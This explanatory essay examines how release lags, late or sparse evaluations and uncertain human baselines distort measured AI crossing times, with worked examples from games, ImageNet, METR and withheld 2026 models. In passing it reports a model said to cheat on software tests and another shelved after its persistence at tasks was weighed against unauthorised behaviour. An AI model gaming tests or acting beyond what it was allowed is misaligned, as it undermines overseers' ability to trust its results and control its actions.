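# Errors in Measuring How Long AI Takes to Cross the Human Skill Range: Release Lags, Late Tests and Uncertain Human Scores

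## What a crossing time is and where errors enter

A crossing time is the interval between when AI first matches a low or average human level at some skill and when it first matches or passes the best humans. Forecasters use crossing times to judge how much warning people would have between AI that does a kind of work passably and AI that does it better than anyone alive. Chess programs took about half a century to cross this range, while programs that label photographs took a few years. Both figures contain errors because observers have to infer the dates by comparing one model's published score on one test with the score of some group of people.

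These figures matter partly because people dispute how wide the human range is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, has argued that humans occupy a very narrow band of cognitive performance, with the "village idiot" close to Einstein. If that is right, and if the effort of building AI follows the same scale, a machine that took decades to reach the bottom of the band could pass the top soon afterwards. *Where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* calls that prospect disorienting and, if the AI is badly aligned, dangerous. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, presents evidence on the other side. It reports that machines took decades to get from low to top human play in chess, Go and checkers, but warns that board games may be unusual.

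AI Impacts also distinguishes between measuring the range by how well people perform and measuring it by how much development effort it takes to build a machine that performs as well. Test scores measure performance, and the computing power used in training is a rough proxy for effort. Each measure gives a different way to calculate a crossing time.

### The human range and its levels

The human range at a skill runs from the weakest performers to the strongest. To measure how long AI takes to cross it, researchers pick a lower level, such as a beginner or an average adult, and an upper level, such as a professional or the best player ever. The literal bottom of the range wouldn't be useful as the lower level, because a comatose person fails at almost any cognitive task. Each level needs a human baseline, which is the score researchers assign to that group on a test. The crossing date for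 a level is the date AI first reaches it, and the crossing time is the upper crossing date minus the lower one.

The choice of skill levels can change the measured crossing time considerably. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places a beginner at 800 on the Elo rating scale, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the best human on record at 2882. Any two of these four levels define a range, so the same history of chess programs gives six possible crossing times. The date when machines passed the top level could be either 1997, when Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov, or 2006, when a machine's rating first exceeded every human rating.

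Image classification gives a closer comparison, because two projects worked from the same contest. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program is correct if any of its five guesses names the right category. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the task, and their median error rate was 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The better of two practised annotators had an error rate of 5.1%, and a network from He and colleagues reached 4.5% in 2015, which makes the crossing time three years.

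*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that started from a prompt by AI Impacts, also used the 5.1% figure, but as the *average* human level. It put the beginner level at about twice that error, which AI reached in 2013, and the superhuman level at half of it, which AI reached in 2017. By these definitions, AI took four years to go from beginner to superhuman. Both accounts have AI passing 5.1% in 2015, but they place that figure at different points in the human range. "Average" is hard to defend, because the 5.1% came from a person who had studied the categories beforehand. The top of the range is also uncertain. AI Impacts conceded that few people practise this task, so nobody knows what a very gifted and well-trained person would score.

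The lower level is just as easy to misplace. If AI Impacts had used the weakest of its five volunteers, who had 26% error, instead of the median, the crossing time would have grown from three years to four. The winning program of 2011 had already matched that volunteer's error.

Some skills have no usable score at one end of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that poker programs played almost entirely against professionals and other programs, so when they passed a casual player is largely guesswork. A test can also be too hard to show when AI passed the low end of the human range. In one sitting of the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to "high professional" level. That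 interval is not directly comparable with the one for chess, which ends at the best-ever human rating, a higher standard.

### Two routes to the figure

The direct way to measure a crossing time is to subtract the date of the first result at the lower level from the date of the first result at the upper level.

The indirect route goes through training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Compute grows so fast that researchers count it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. Let W, the compute width, be the number of OOMs that separate AI at the lower human level from AI at the upper one. Let g, the growth rate, be the number of OOMs by which the compute of the largest training runs grows each year. Then:

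T = W / g

If the width is 2 OOMs and compute grows fivefold a year, g is the base-10 logarithm of 5, or 0.70, and the crossing takes about 2.9 years.

Algorithms improve as well, so the same number of operations gives more performance each year. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for this, so that equal amounts give equal performance. In its report on the speed of AI takeoff, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy writes it as software quality multiplied by physical compute, so the growth rates of the two, measured in OOMs, add. If better algorithms double the value of each operation every year, roughly the pace Open Philanthropy gave for software at the time, they add 0.30 OOMs a year to g, raising it from 0.70 to 1.00. The same width of 2 OOMs then takes 2.0 years to cross. W and g must both be measured in the same kind of compute. Dividing a width in effective compute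 by the growth of physical compute alone would give 2.9 years, more than 40% too long.

Open Philanthropy used the same division to estimate a related crossing time, how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to perform all of them. Its best guess for the distance was 4 OOMs of effective compute. With human investment as the only driver, growth began at about 0.7 OOMs a year and fell to about 0.4, averaging 0.5, so the crossing would take 4 divided by 0.5, or 8 years. Because growth can change during the crossing, g has to be an average over the whole period, and today's rate may be a poor guide to it. The difficulty about levels also arises here, since Open Philanthropy called its choice of starting point "fairly arbitrary". It also thought any distance from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, which at the same average speed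 gives a range of 2 to 16 years.

Division and subtraction measure slightly different intervals. W/g does not use release or test dates, so it approximates the time between two training runs, while subtraction usually gives the time between two published scores. The results can therefore differ even when nobody has made a mistake. Both methods share the weakness of depending on human baselines to locate the start and end of the range.

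### The timeline of a model

A model goes through several steps between its training and the publication of a score. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, went through them in early 2026. The February and April dates come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the May date comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart by a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

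| Date in 2026 | Event | Who gained access or information |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | An early version enters internal use | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic releases the model to selected partners and publishes its own test results | Partners can use it; the public can read the scores |
| 8 May | METR adds the model to its chart | The public can read an outside measurement |

The release lag is the time from the end of a model's training to its release. Both dates need care because the model can change between them. Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then adjust it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it had kept testing and improving the model since. The version people later used therefore differed from the August one. Similarly, most of the scores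 Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April are for the final version, but staff there had an early version in February, and a skill visible in April may have been weaker or absent then.

A release date can also be ambiguous, because access may be limited to some users or some skills. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners and decided against general release. The public later got a successor, Claude Fable 5, which, according to *Behold Mythos!*, is identical to the restricted Claude Mythos 5 except that it does not respond to prompts in certain fields, including security and biology. Fable 5 therefore has a public release date for essay writing but not for breaking into software. A researcher who wants the date of public access to the latter skill has only a censored date, meaning one known only to fall after a certain point.

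The evaluation delay is the time between a model's release and its first usable score on a given test, so it can differ from test to test for the same model. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results on many benchmarks the day it released the model to partners, so the delay for those was zero. The delay was 31 days for METR's chart, which shows the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. METR estimates that one evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, publishes results only once a model is public, and skips some models. When it added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a published score can still be too imprecise to date a crossing.

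### The error equation

Take the end of training as the moment at which a capability comes into being. The date of a published score is then the end of training plus the release lag plus the evaluation delay. Write R for the release lag and E for the evaluation delay, with a subscript 1 for the model that crosses the lower level and 2 for the model that crosses the upper one. Subtracting the lower date from the upper date gives:

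Observed T = true T + (R₂ − R₁) + (E₂ − E₁) + H

The bracket with R is the change in release lag between the two models. If developers held back the later model for longer than the earlier one, the observed interval is too long. The bracket with E is the change in evaluation delay. It is negative when testers took longer to test the earlier model than the later one, as happens when somebody invents a test years after AI has passed the lower level.

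H is the error from misplaced human levels. If the upper baseline is too low, AI seems to pass the best humans too early, and the measured interval is too short. If the lower baseline is too low, AI seems to enter the human range too early, and the measured interval is too long. The error in time is the error in points divided by the rate at which AI scores were rising. Where AI gains 10 points a year, an upper baseline 5 points too low makes the upper crossing date half a year too early. When both baselines are 5 points too low, the timing errors cancel only if AI was improving equally fast at both levels.

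Suppose the true crossing time is 36 months. The lower model had a release lag of 3 months and an evaluation delay of 2 months, while the upper model had a release lag of 7 months and an evaluation delay of 1 month. The upper baseline is also too low, which makes the upper date 4 months earlier. The observed interval is 36 + 4 − 1 − 4 = 35 months. This is only 1 month too short, even though the lower date is 5 months late and the upper date is 4 months late. A plausible interval is therefore weak evidence that the dates behind it are accurate.

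A lag that is the same at both ends of a crossing doesn't affect the measured crossing time. If every model is released after six months and scored two months later, both crossing dates are eight months late, but the interval between them is correct. A lag that changes does cause an error. If it grows steadily by one month each year, every measured crossing time is a twelfth too long. If it changes suddenly, the relative error is larger for recent, fast crossings than for old, slow ones. Four extra months at the upper end are less than 1% of the 49 years that AI Impacts gives for chess, but 11% of a three-year crossing.

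Some evidence suggests that measured speed depends on whether internal models are included. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models had improved on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's own earlier figure was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models the company had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that someone looking only at public models could still claim a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models make this claim untenable. The gap between 1.7 and 1.9 is small relative to METR's interval, and both figures are for the pace of an index rather than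 a crossing time. But the difference is in the direction the equation predicts, since public data put the upper crossing too late if the strongest recent models stay inside the company.

### Existence, access and knowledge

The equation treats release and testing as sources of error, which is correct only if the question is when a capability existed. The right target can also be the date when the public could use the capability, or the date when the public could know of it. A study of how fast AI can contribute to its own development needs the date of existence, because a company's researchers work with models that nobody outside has. Of the unreleased Anthropic models behind METR's estimate, three finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A study of jobs, or of misuse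 by ordinary users, needs the date of access, so the release lag is part of the true interval and subtracting it would introduce an error.

The date on which people learn of an AI capability matters to anyone who has to react to it, and it can come months after the capability first exists. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That judgment came nearly four months later, even though METR had access to internal data that most observers lack. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders can hardly tell how fast research is going because most of it happens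 inside the leading laboratories.

A study has to use the same kind of date at both ends of the crossing. Suppose it dates the lower crossing by a model's public release and the upper one by the day an internal model finished training. The measured interval is then too short by the earlier model's release lag, and no lag at the upper end offsets the error. If the earlier model were GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and was released in March 2023, the error would be seven months, about a fifth of a three-year crossing.

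## Release records: the gap between training and release

Release lags cancel out of a crossing time only if they are equal at both ends, so the error depends on how much they vary from model to model. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of notable models, says there is often a delay of "weeks or months" between the end of training and the public announcement. Developers rarely publish the date training ended, so outsiders have to measure the lag from some other event, such as the first report of a model's existence or the day staff began to use it. The table gives the start and end points available for eight models.

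| Model | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Reported existence of its forerunner, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, between late January and late April 2024 | Public release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months |
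| o3 | First demonstration, December 2024 | Public release, April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Release to partners, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks; no general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | End of pretraining, about July 2026 (unconfirmed) | Release to first customers, 3 September 2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | None; OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 | No end date |
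| OpenAI's mathematics model | Published results, 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November 2026 | More than 7 weeks |

GPT-4 has the best-documented lag. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Buck and Anders count seven months from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that after pretraining the company fine-tuned an early version to follow instructions, and later a launch version to be more helpful and less harmful. It ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The lag may have been very short if it is counted from the last change to the model.

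The ten-month figure for o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before it answers, rests on weaker evidence. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when a project called Q-star already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. The release date is firm, but the project's existence doesn't show that a training run had finished. If OpenAI had only a small prototype in November 2023 and trained o1 the following summer, the technique stayed secret for ten months, but o1's release lag was much shorter.

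The lag for Claude 3.5 Sonnet can only be estimated as a range. In late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model's training "was conducted 9-12 months ago", which the programmer Simon Willison read as roughly January to April 2024. If training ended somewhere in that window, the lag to the June release was 2 to 5 months. If training filled the whole window, it ended in late April and the lag was about 2 months. Anthropic also released an upgraded model under the same name in October 2024, and if Amodei meant that one, the lag would be 6 to 9 months. He probably meant the June model, because the same essay puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release 15 months after GPT-4's.

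OpenAI announced both dates for o3, but the earlier one is the date of a demonstration. The model it showed had already been trained, so the lag between that training and release was at least four months. Some of o3's results were public throughout that period, so a study of public knowledge would date the model to December 2024, while a study of public access would date it to April 2025.

### Models with no public release date

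Mythos Preview never reached the general public, though press coverage can suggest otherwise. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described it as a public version of the restricted model. An analyst who took that literally would record a release lag of 105 days for Mythos Preview, counted from its first internal use. But Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, as two configurations of "a new large language model", so the release lag of Mythos Preview still has no end date. The 105 days are a reasonable estimate of how long the public waited for that general level of ability.

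While Mythos Preview was still unreleased, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anyone who dated crossings from Anthropic's public models that spring was therefore measuring models less capable than the company's best.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk in the model, so the public knew of it 27 days before anyone outside could get it through the September launch. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* says that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers to follow. The record lacks a date from OpenAI for the end of training. A tracking page, *GPT 6*, estimates that pretraining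 ended in about July. It also lists a pause from 14 to 28 August in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers. If the run that resumed on 28 August contributed to the released model, training ended less than a week before release. The lag is therefore about two months if measured from the outsider's estimate for the end of pretraining, but only a few days if measured from the end of that later run.

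OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). Customers waited 50 days between the two announcements for a replacement. That figure can't be used as the lag between training and release for either model, because OpenAI has not given a training date for either.

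OpenAI published 722 of its mathematics model's manuscripts on 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model was still unreleased on 24 November, when Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* described its proofs for hundreds of problems. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the communities behind the proof-checking software Lean said they had verified it formally.

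A withheld model of this kind leaves two dates censored in opposite directions. The published proofs show that the capability existed by 6 October, but not when it first appeared. The public still could not use it on 24 November, and may never be able to. Suppose a public model reached the lower human level at some branch of mathematics in November 2024, and only a withheld model has reached the upper level. The crossing time for public access can then be given only as "more than 24 months" until a public model reaches the upper level. The first public model to do so sets the crossing date, even if it is a different model from a different company.

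Dropping such cases because they have no date would make the average too short, since the remaining crossings would be the ones that finished early enough to observe. Recording the withheld model's announcement as its release also understates the time, because it ends the interval before the public has access.

More models may be held back after training. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), written for Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources, including some employees who said that parts of the next generation may never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Exame adds that Anthropic had postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety. Unlike a delayed release, a pause in training delays the capability itself, so it lengthens the true crossing time without changing the release lag.

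### Release dates by region

Even a general release may reach some countries late or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law.

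Few of these delays affected the frontier. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web application of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through its programming interface from the first day. If a study took this model as its upper crossing, the date would be 71 days later for ordinary European users than for American users or European developers, a difference equal to 19% of a one-year crossing.

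Access can also end after release. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull the widely available Fable and the restricted Mythos. By 9 November 2026 the company was offering a successor to all users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A first release date marks only the start of access, so a study of how long people had to adapt would need to subtract any interruption.

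### What changing lags do to a crossing time

The error equation adds the change in release lag to the true interval. Suppose AI takes 24 months to cross some range, measured between the dates when the two capabilities first existed. If the earlier model waited 7 months for release and the later one waited 1 month, the releases are 24 + 1 − 7 = 18 months apart. If the lags are reversed, the releases are 24 + 7 − 1 = 30 months apart. The measured interval is a quarter shorter than the true one in the first case and a quarter longer in the second, so anyone comparing the two figures would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

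Those examples assume that the lags are known, which for most models they are not. Treat each lag instead as a random draw with a standard deviation of 3 months, and assume that the two draws are independent. The variances add, so the error in the interval has a standard deviation of:

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 months

That is 35% of a one-year crossing, 12% of a three-year one and 0.7% of the 49-year crossing in chess.

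A standard deviation of three months is plausible for the lags. The six lags in the table with both a start and an end have a standard deviation of about 3.4 months, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts as 3.5 months and GPT-6 Astra as 1.5. This is a rough check, because the lags are measured from different kinds of event. The assumption that the lags are independent is more doubtful. Two models from one company may go through similar safety tests and face similar commercial pressure, so if one has a long lag, the other is more likely to have one too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the lags, the standard deviation of the interval falls from 4.2 months to 3.0. Averaging over many skills would reduce the error less than it might seem, because one late release can delay the measured crossing in all of them.

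### Why subtracting the lag can overcorrect

Subtracting both lags from a release date gives the right crossing date only if the released model already had the relevant ability when pretraining ended, and often it did not. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4, which Willison quoted, credited six months of alignment work with the company's "best-ever results" on factuality, among other things. If GPT-4 passed a human level on a test of factual accuracy because of that work, August 2022 is too early a date for the crossing.

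Reinforcement learning makes the problem larger. According to Amodei's essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, essentially a pretrained model, and about a month later released R1, which added a stage of reinforcement learning. Amodei wrote that this training greatly improves performance on mathematics and coding competitions, and that raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Dating R1's mathematical skill to the end of V3's pretraining would be too early, because R1 gained that skill later.

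The size of the overcorrection depends on when the model reached the human level between the end of pretraining and release. If the model was released R months after pretraining ended and needed u months of further training to reach that level, the right amount to subtract from the release date is R − u. Suppose two models were released 30 months apart, the earlier one 1 month after its pretraining ended and the later one 7 months after. Subtracting the full lags gives a crossing time of 30 + 1 − 7 = 24 months. But if the earlier model had the skill by the end of pretraining, and the later one acquired it only after four months of post-training, the right corrections are 1 month and 3 months. The true crossing time is then 30 + 1 − 3 = 28 months, so subtracting the full lags makes it four months too short.

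Outsiders seldom know u, but they can say that each capability appeared between the end of pretraining and release, provided that the released model has it. In this example, the crossing time is therefore between 23 and 31 months. It is 23 months if the later model had the skill at the end of pretraining and the earlier one gained it only at release, and 31 months if it was the other way round. This range is wide, but reporting a corrected figure of exactly 24 months would claim more precision than outsiders have.

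Post-training can also hide a skill. OpenAI found that its early GPT-4 carried greater risks than the launch version in areas such as finding sellers of illegal goods and planning attacks. Fable 5's safeguards hide some of what the model can do in biology and cybersecurity. On tests of such skills, the released version may score lower than the internal one. A date for the capability based on the released version's score would then be too late, even after a full correction for the release lag.

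Dated scores from intermediate versions would remove most of this uncertainty. OpenAI built automatic evaluations partly to compare versions of GPT-4 during training, and Anthropic takes snapshots of its models at various points. If the companies published a date with each of these scores, analysts could see when a model passed a human level and would not have to guess u.

### Whether lags are shrinking or growing

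A steady trend in lags would bias every recent crossing time in the same direction, and researchers disagree about which way the trend runs. Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the lag. They say companies now release most models fairly soon after training and evaluation, and OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months again without losing ground to competitors. Their best guess is that working inside a leading company is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers everything useful for safety research, including rumours and unpublished methods, so it isn't an estimate of the release lag.

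*Beware delaying public deployment*, by the forecasting group AI Futures, raises the opposite concern. Written about four months after Mythos Preview entered internal use, it argues that well-meant safety measures may be widening the gap between the AI that companies use and the AI the public has. A company that has to wait before selling a model can still use it to build the next one. The paper cites as examples Anthropic's decision on Mythos and the US government's restrictions on Fable and on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It also points to laws that set conditions for public release, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

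These positions are fairly close. Buck and Anders expect the trend to reverse if one company pulls far enough ahead that it no longer fears its rivals. A year earlier, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) argued that a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. It cited an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the leading mathematics competition and that the company would not release for months.

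The 2026 cases in which companies released the model fit the competitive account. Mythos Preview reached its partners in six weeks, and GPT-6 Astra probably reached its first customers within two months of pretraining, compared with seven months for GPT-4. In GovAI's records, regional delays also became rarer over time, and no publicly released model had one in the first five months of 2026. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, which weakens one of AI Futures' examples. However, the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the data end.

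The evidence on the strongest models supports AI Futures. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were never released to the public, and the mathematics models are still unreleased. One of the unreleased Anthropic models in METR's November assessment had finished training in July, so its lag was already about three months or more. OpenAI has told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic has told Axios that it may hold models back even when that is costly. These models matter more for measuring crossing times than typical commercial releases do, because the strongest model is usually the first to pass the best humans. If companies hold back such models for longer than they held back the models that reached the lower human level, intervals between public releases will overstate how long the crossing took.

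Lists of completed lags tend to miss this. In November 2026, a model that finished training in September can appear in such a list only if its lag was about two months or less, so recent lags look short partly because the long ones haven't ended. Suppose a company releases three models 1, 2 and 3 months after training, and still holds two others 6 months after training. The average lag of the released models is 2 months, but the average for all five is at least 3.6 months and will rise for as long as the company keeps the other two. The median of all five is 3 months however long it keeps them, so the median, reported with the number of models still withheld, is a safer summary than an average of completed lags.

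## Test records: late, sparse and revised evaluations

Researchers can treat a model's release date as a crossing date only once someone has scored the model against a human level. Often nobody did so at the right time, so they can only bound the date, knowing that AI had reached the level by a certain year or had not yet reached it.

### Go, chess and poker

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could conclude only that programs were playing better than human beginners by 1987. The evidence is informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. Programs at the time rarely played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings. The date when programs surpassed beginners is therefore censored, and could be any time before 1987.

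The top date is much firmer. In May 2017 the program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are too few to prove that it was the stronger player, but in October its developer, DeepMind, revealed a version that had won 89 of 100 games against the May version. In the Elo system, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so the October version would have been stronger than Ke Jie if the May version could beat him in more than 11% of games.

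Grace puts the crossing in Go at more than 30 years. It took at most 49, because Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 and no machine can have reached beginner level before that. A table of crossing times that lists "30" therefore gives the shortest value the evidence allows. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about when machines reached beginner level.

The 49-year figure for chess depends on an uncertain starting date. AI Impacts took the date from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which shows a machine at about 800 Elo in 1957. Another unsourced graph, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date, partly to err towards a narrow human range. The first complete chess program seems to date from 1957, so a rating for 1950 is hard to interpret.

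The 1997 end date is weaker than the 2006 one, because beating Kasparov doesn't show that Deep Blue had the higher rating. The 2006 date comes from a Swedish list of chess computers, on which the program Rybka had 2902 points, while the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Elo ratings are relative to a pool of players, so the 51-point lead means little unless the computer and human ratings share a scale. Depending on which start and end dates are used, the crossing took 40 to 56 years.

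The start and end dates for poker are both uncertain. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* gives 18 years for limit hold 'em, from 1997, when the program Loki played "better than average", to 2015, when Cepheus became unbeatable. But Loki was already above average, so programs must have reached the average earlier, possibly as early as 1983, when the program ORAC reportedly did well in private tests. Being unbeatable is also a higher standard than beating the best humans. Polaris, which dates from 2007, beat a team of six professionals, though it lost narrowly to two others. The crossing took between 10 and 32 years, depending on which programs one accepts.

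### Gaps between tests

Even when people test AI regularly, a crossing usually happens between two tests and shows up only at the second. Suppose tests come every D months and the crossing is equally likely to fall at any point between them. Each crossing date is then late by D/2 on average. The average cancels from the crossing time, but the scatter around it remains. A delay spread evenly between 0 and D has a variance of D²/12. Adding the variances of two independent delays, as for release lags, gives the error in the interval a standard deviation of:

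√(D²/12 + D²/12) = D/√6 ≈ 0.41 D

This error is about 2.4 months when tests are six months apart and 4.9 months when they are yearly, as in the ImageNet contests. An error of 4.9 months is 14% of a three-year crossing.

When tests are evenly spaced, the measured interval is also always a whole multiple of D. If a crossing takes two months and tests come every six, the measured time will be zero in two-thirds of cases and six months in the rest. The average is the correct two months, but each measurement is off by either two or four months.

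The delays don't cancel out if testing becomes more frequent. If tests came every 24 months when AI passed the lower level and every 2 months when it passed the upper one, the lower date would be 12 months late on average and the upper date 1 month late. The measured crossing would then be 11 months too short on average. Measurements are likely to have this bias for skills that attract more testers as AI improves at them.

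Testing delays can also change quickly from one model to the next. METR added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its time-horizon chart on 4 February 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was twice as long as GPT-5.2's, and that it was released about two months later. Someone who dated the models by when their scores appeared would conclude that the length of task AI could do had doubled in 16 days. METR avoids this error by plotting release dates, but it can't plot models it hasn't measured. In early September, its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. If one of these was the first to pass some level, the chart will show a later model as the first.

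Outside testers are also short of time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and they often share one connection with capped usage. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. The model's system card included METR's summary, so the public did not have to wait for it, but five tasks are too few to estimate a time horizon precisely.

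### When a test runs out of hard tasks

On 8 May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, using tests it had run on an early version in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, the technology news site The Decoder reported. The estimate was a lower bound because METR had too few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none was longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026).

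Lee explains that to measure a model's ability precisely, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. If the model solves some of the hardest tasks, few are left to show where its ability stops.

A range in hours can be converted into calendar time using the doubling time, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives as four months on METR's original chart. At that rate, going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee quotes an interval of 5 to 66 hours, or 15 months. Part of this uncertainty comes from METR's choice of tasks. That part affects every model, so it partly cancels when one date is subtracted from another. It cancels less near the test's ceiling, because tasks that are too hard for a model limit its estimate, and the test has many of these for weaker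 models but almost none for the strongest.

Suppose the upper human level is a task that takes an expert 40 hours. In May 2026 nobody could tell from METR's chart whether Mythos Preview had reached it. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer. If a longer test shows that a model is well past 40 hours, the crossing happened between the last model that clearly fell short and the model that passed. Dating the crossing by the new test would make it look later than it was.

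A harder test may also measure a somewhat different skill. METR's update included more open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful. If a researcher uses the old tasks to date when AI entered the human range and the new tasks to date when it passed the top, part of the measured interval may reflect the change from testing coding to testing judgment.

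### How test conditions decide a crossing

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can see, do and remember. On 3 September 2026, the choice of harness decided whether GPT-6 Astra had matched people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, so the human reference is 100%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for two harnesses:

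| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, compressed when it grows long | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

If the human level is set at 95%, the second row gives a crossing date of 3 September 2026, while the first gives only a censored date, after 3 September. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% under the adapter, 34 points above its best result under the standard harness.

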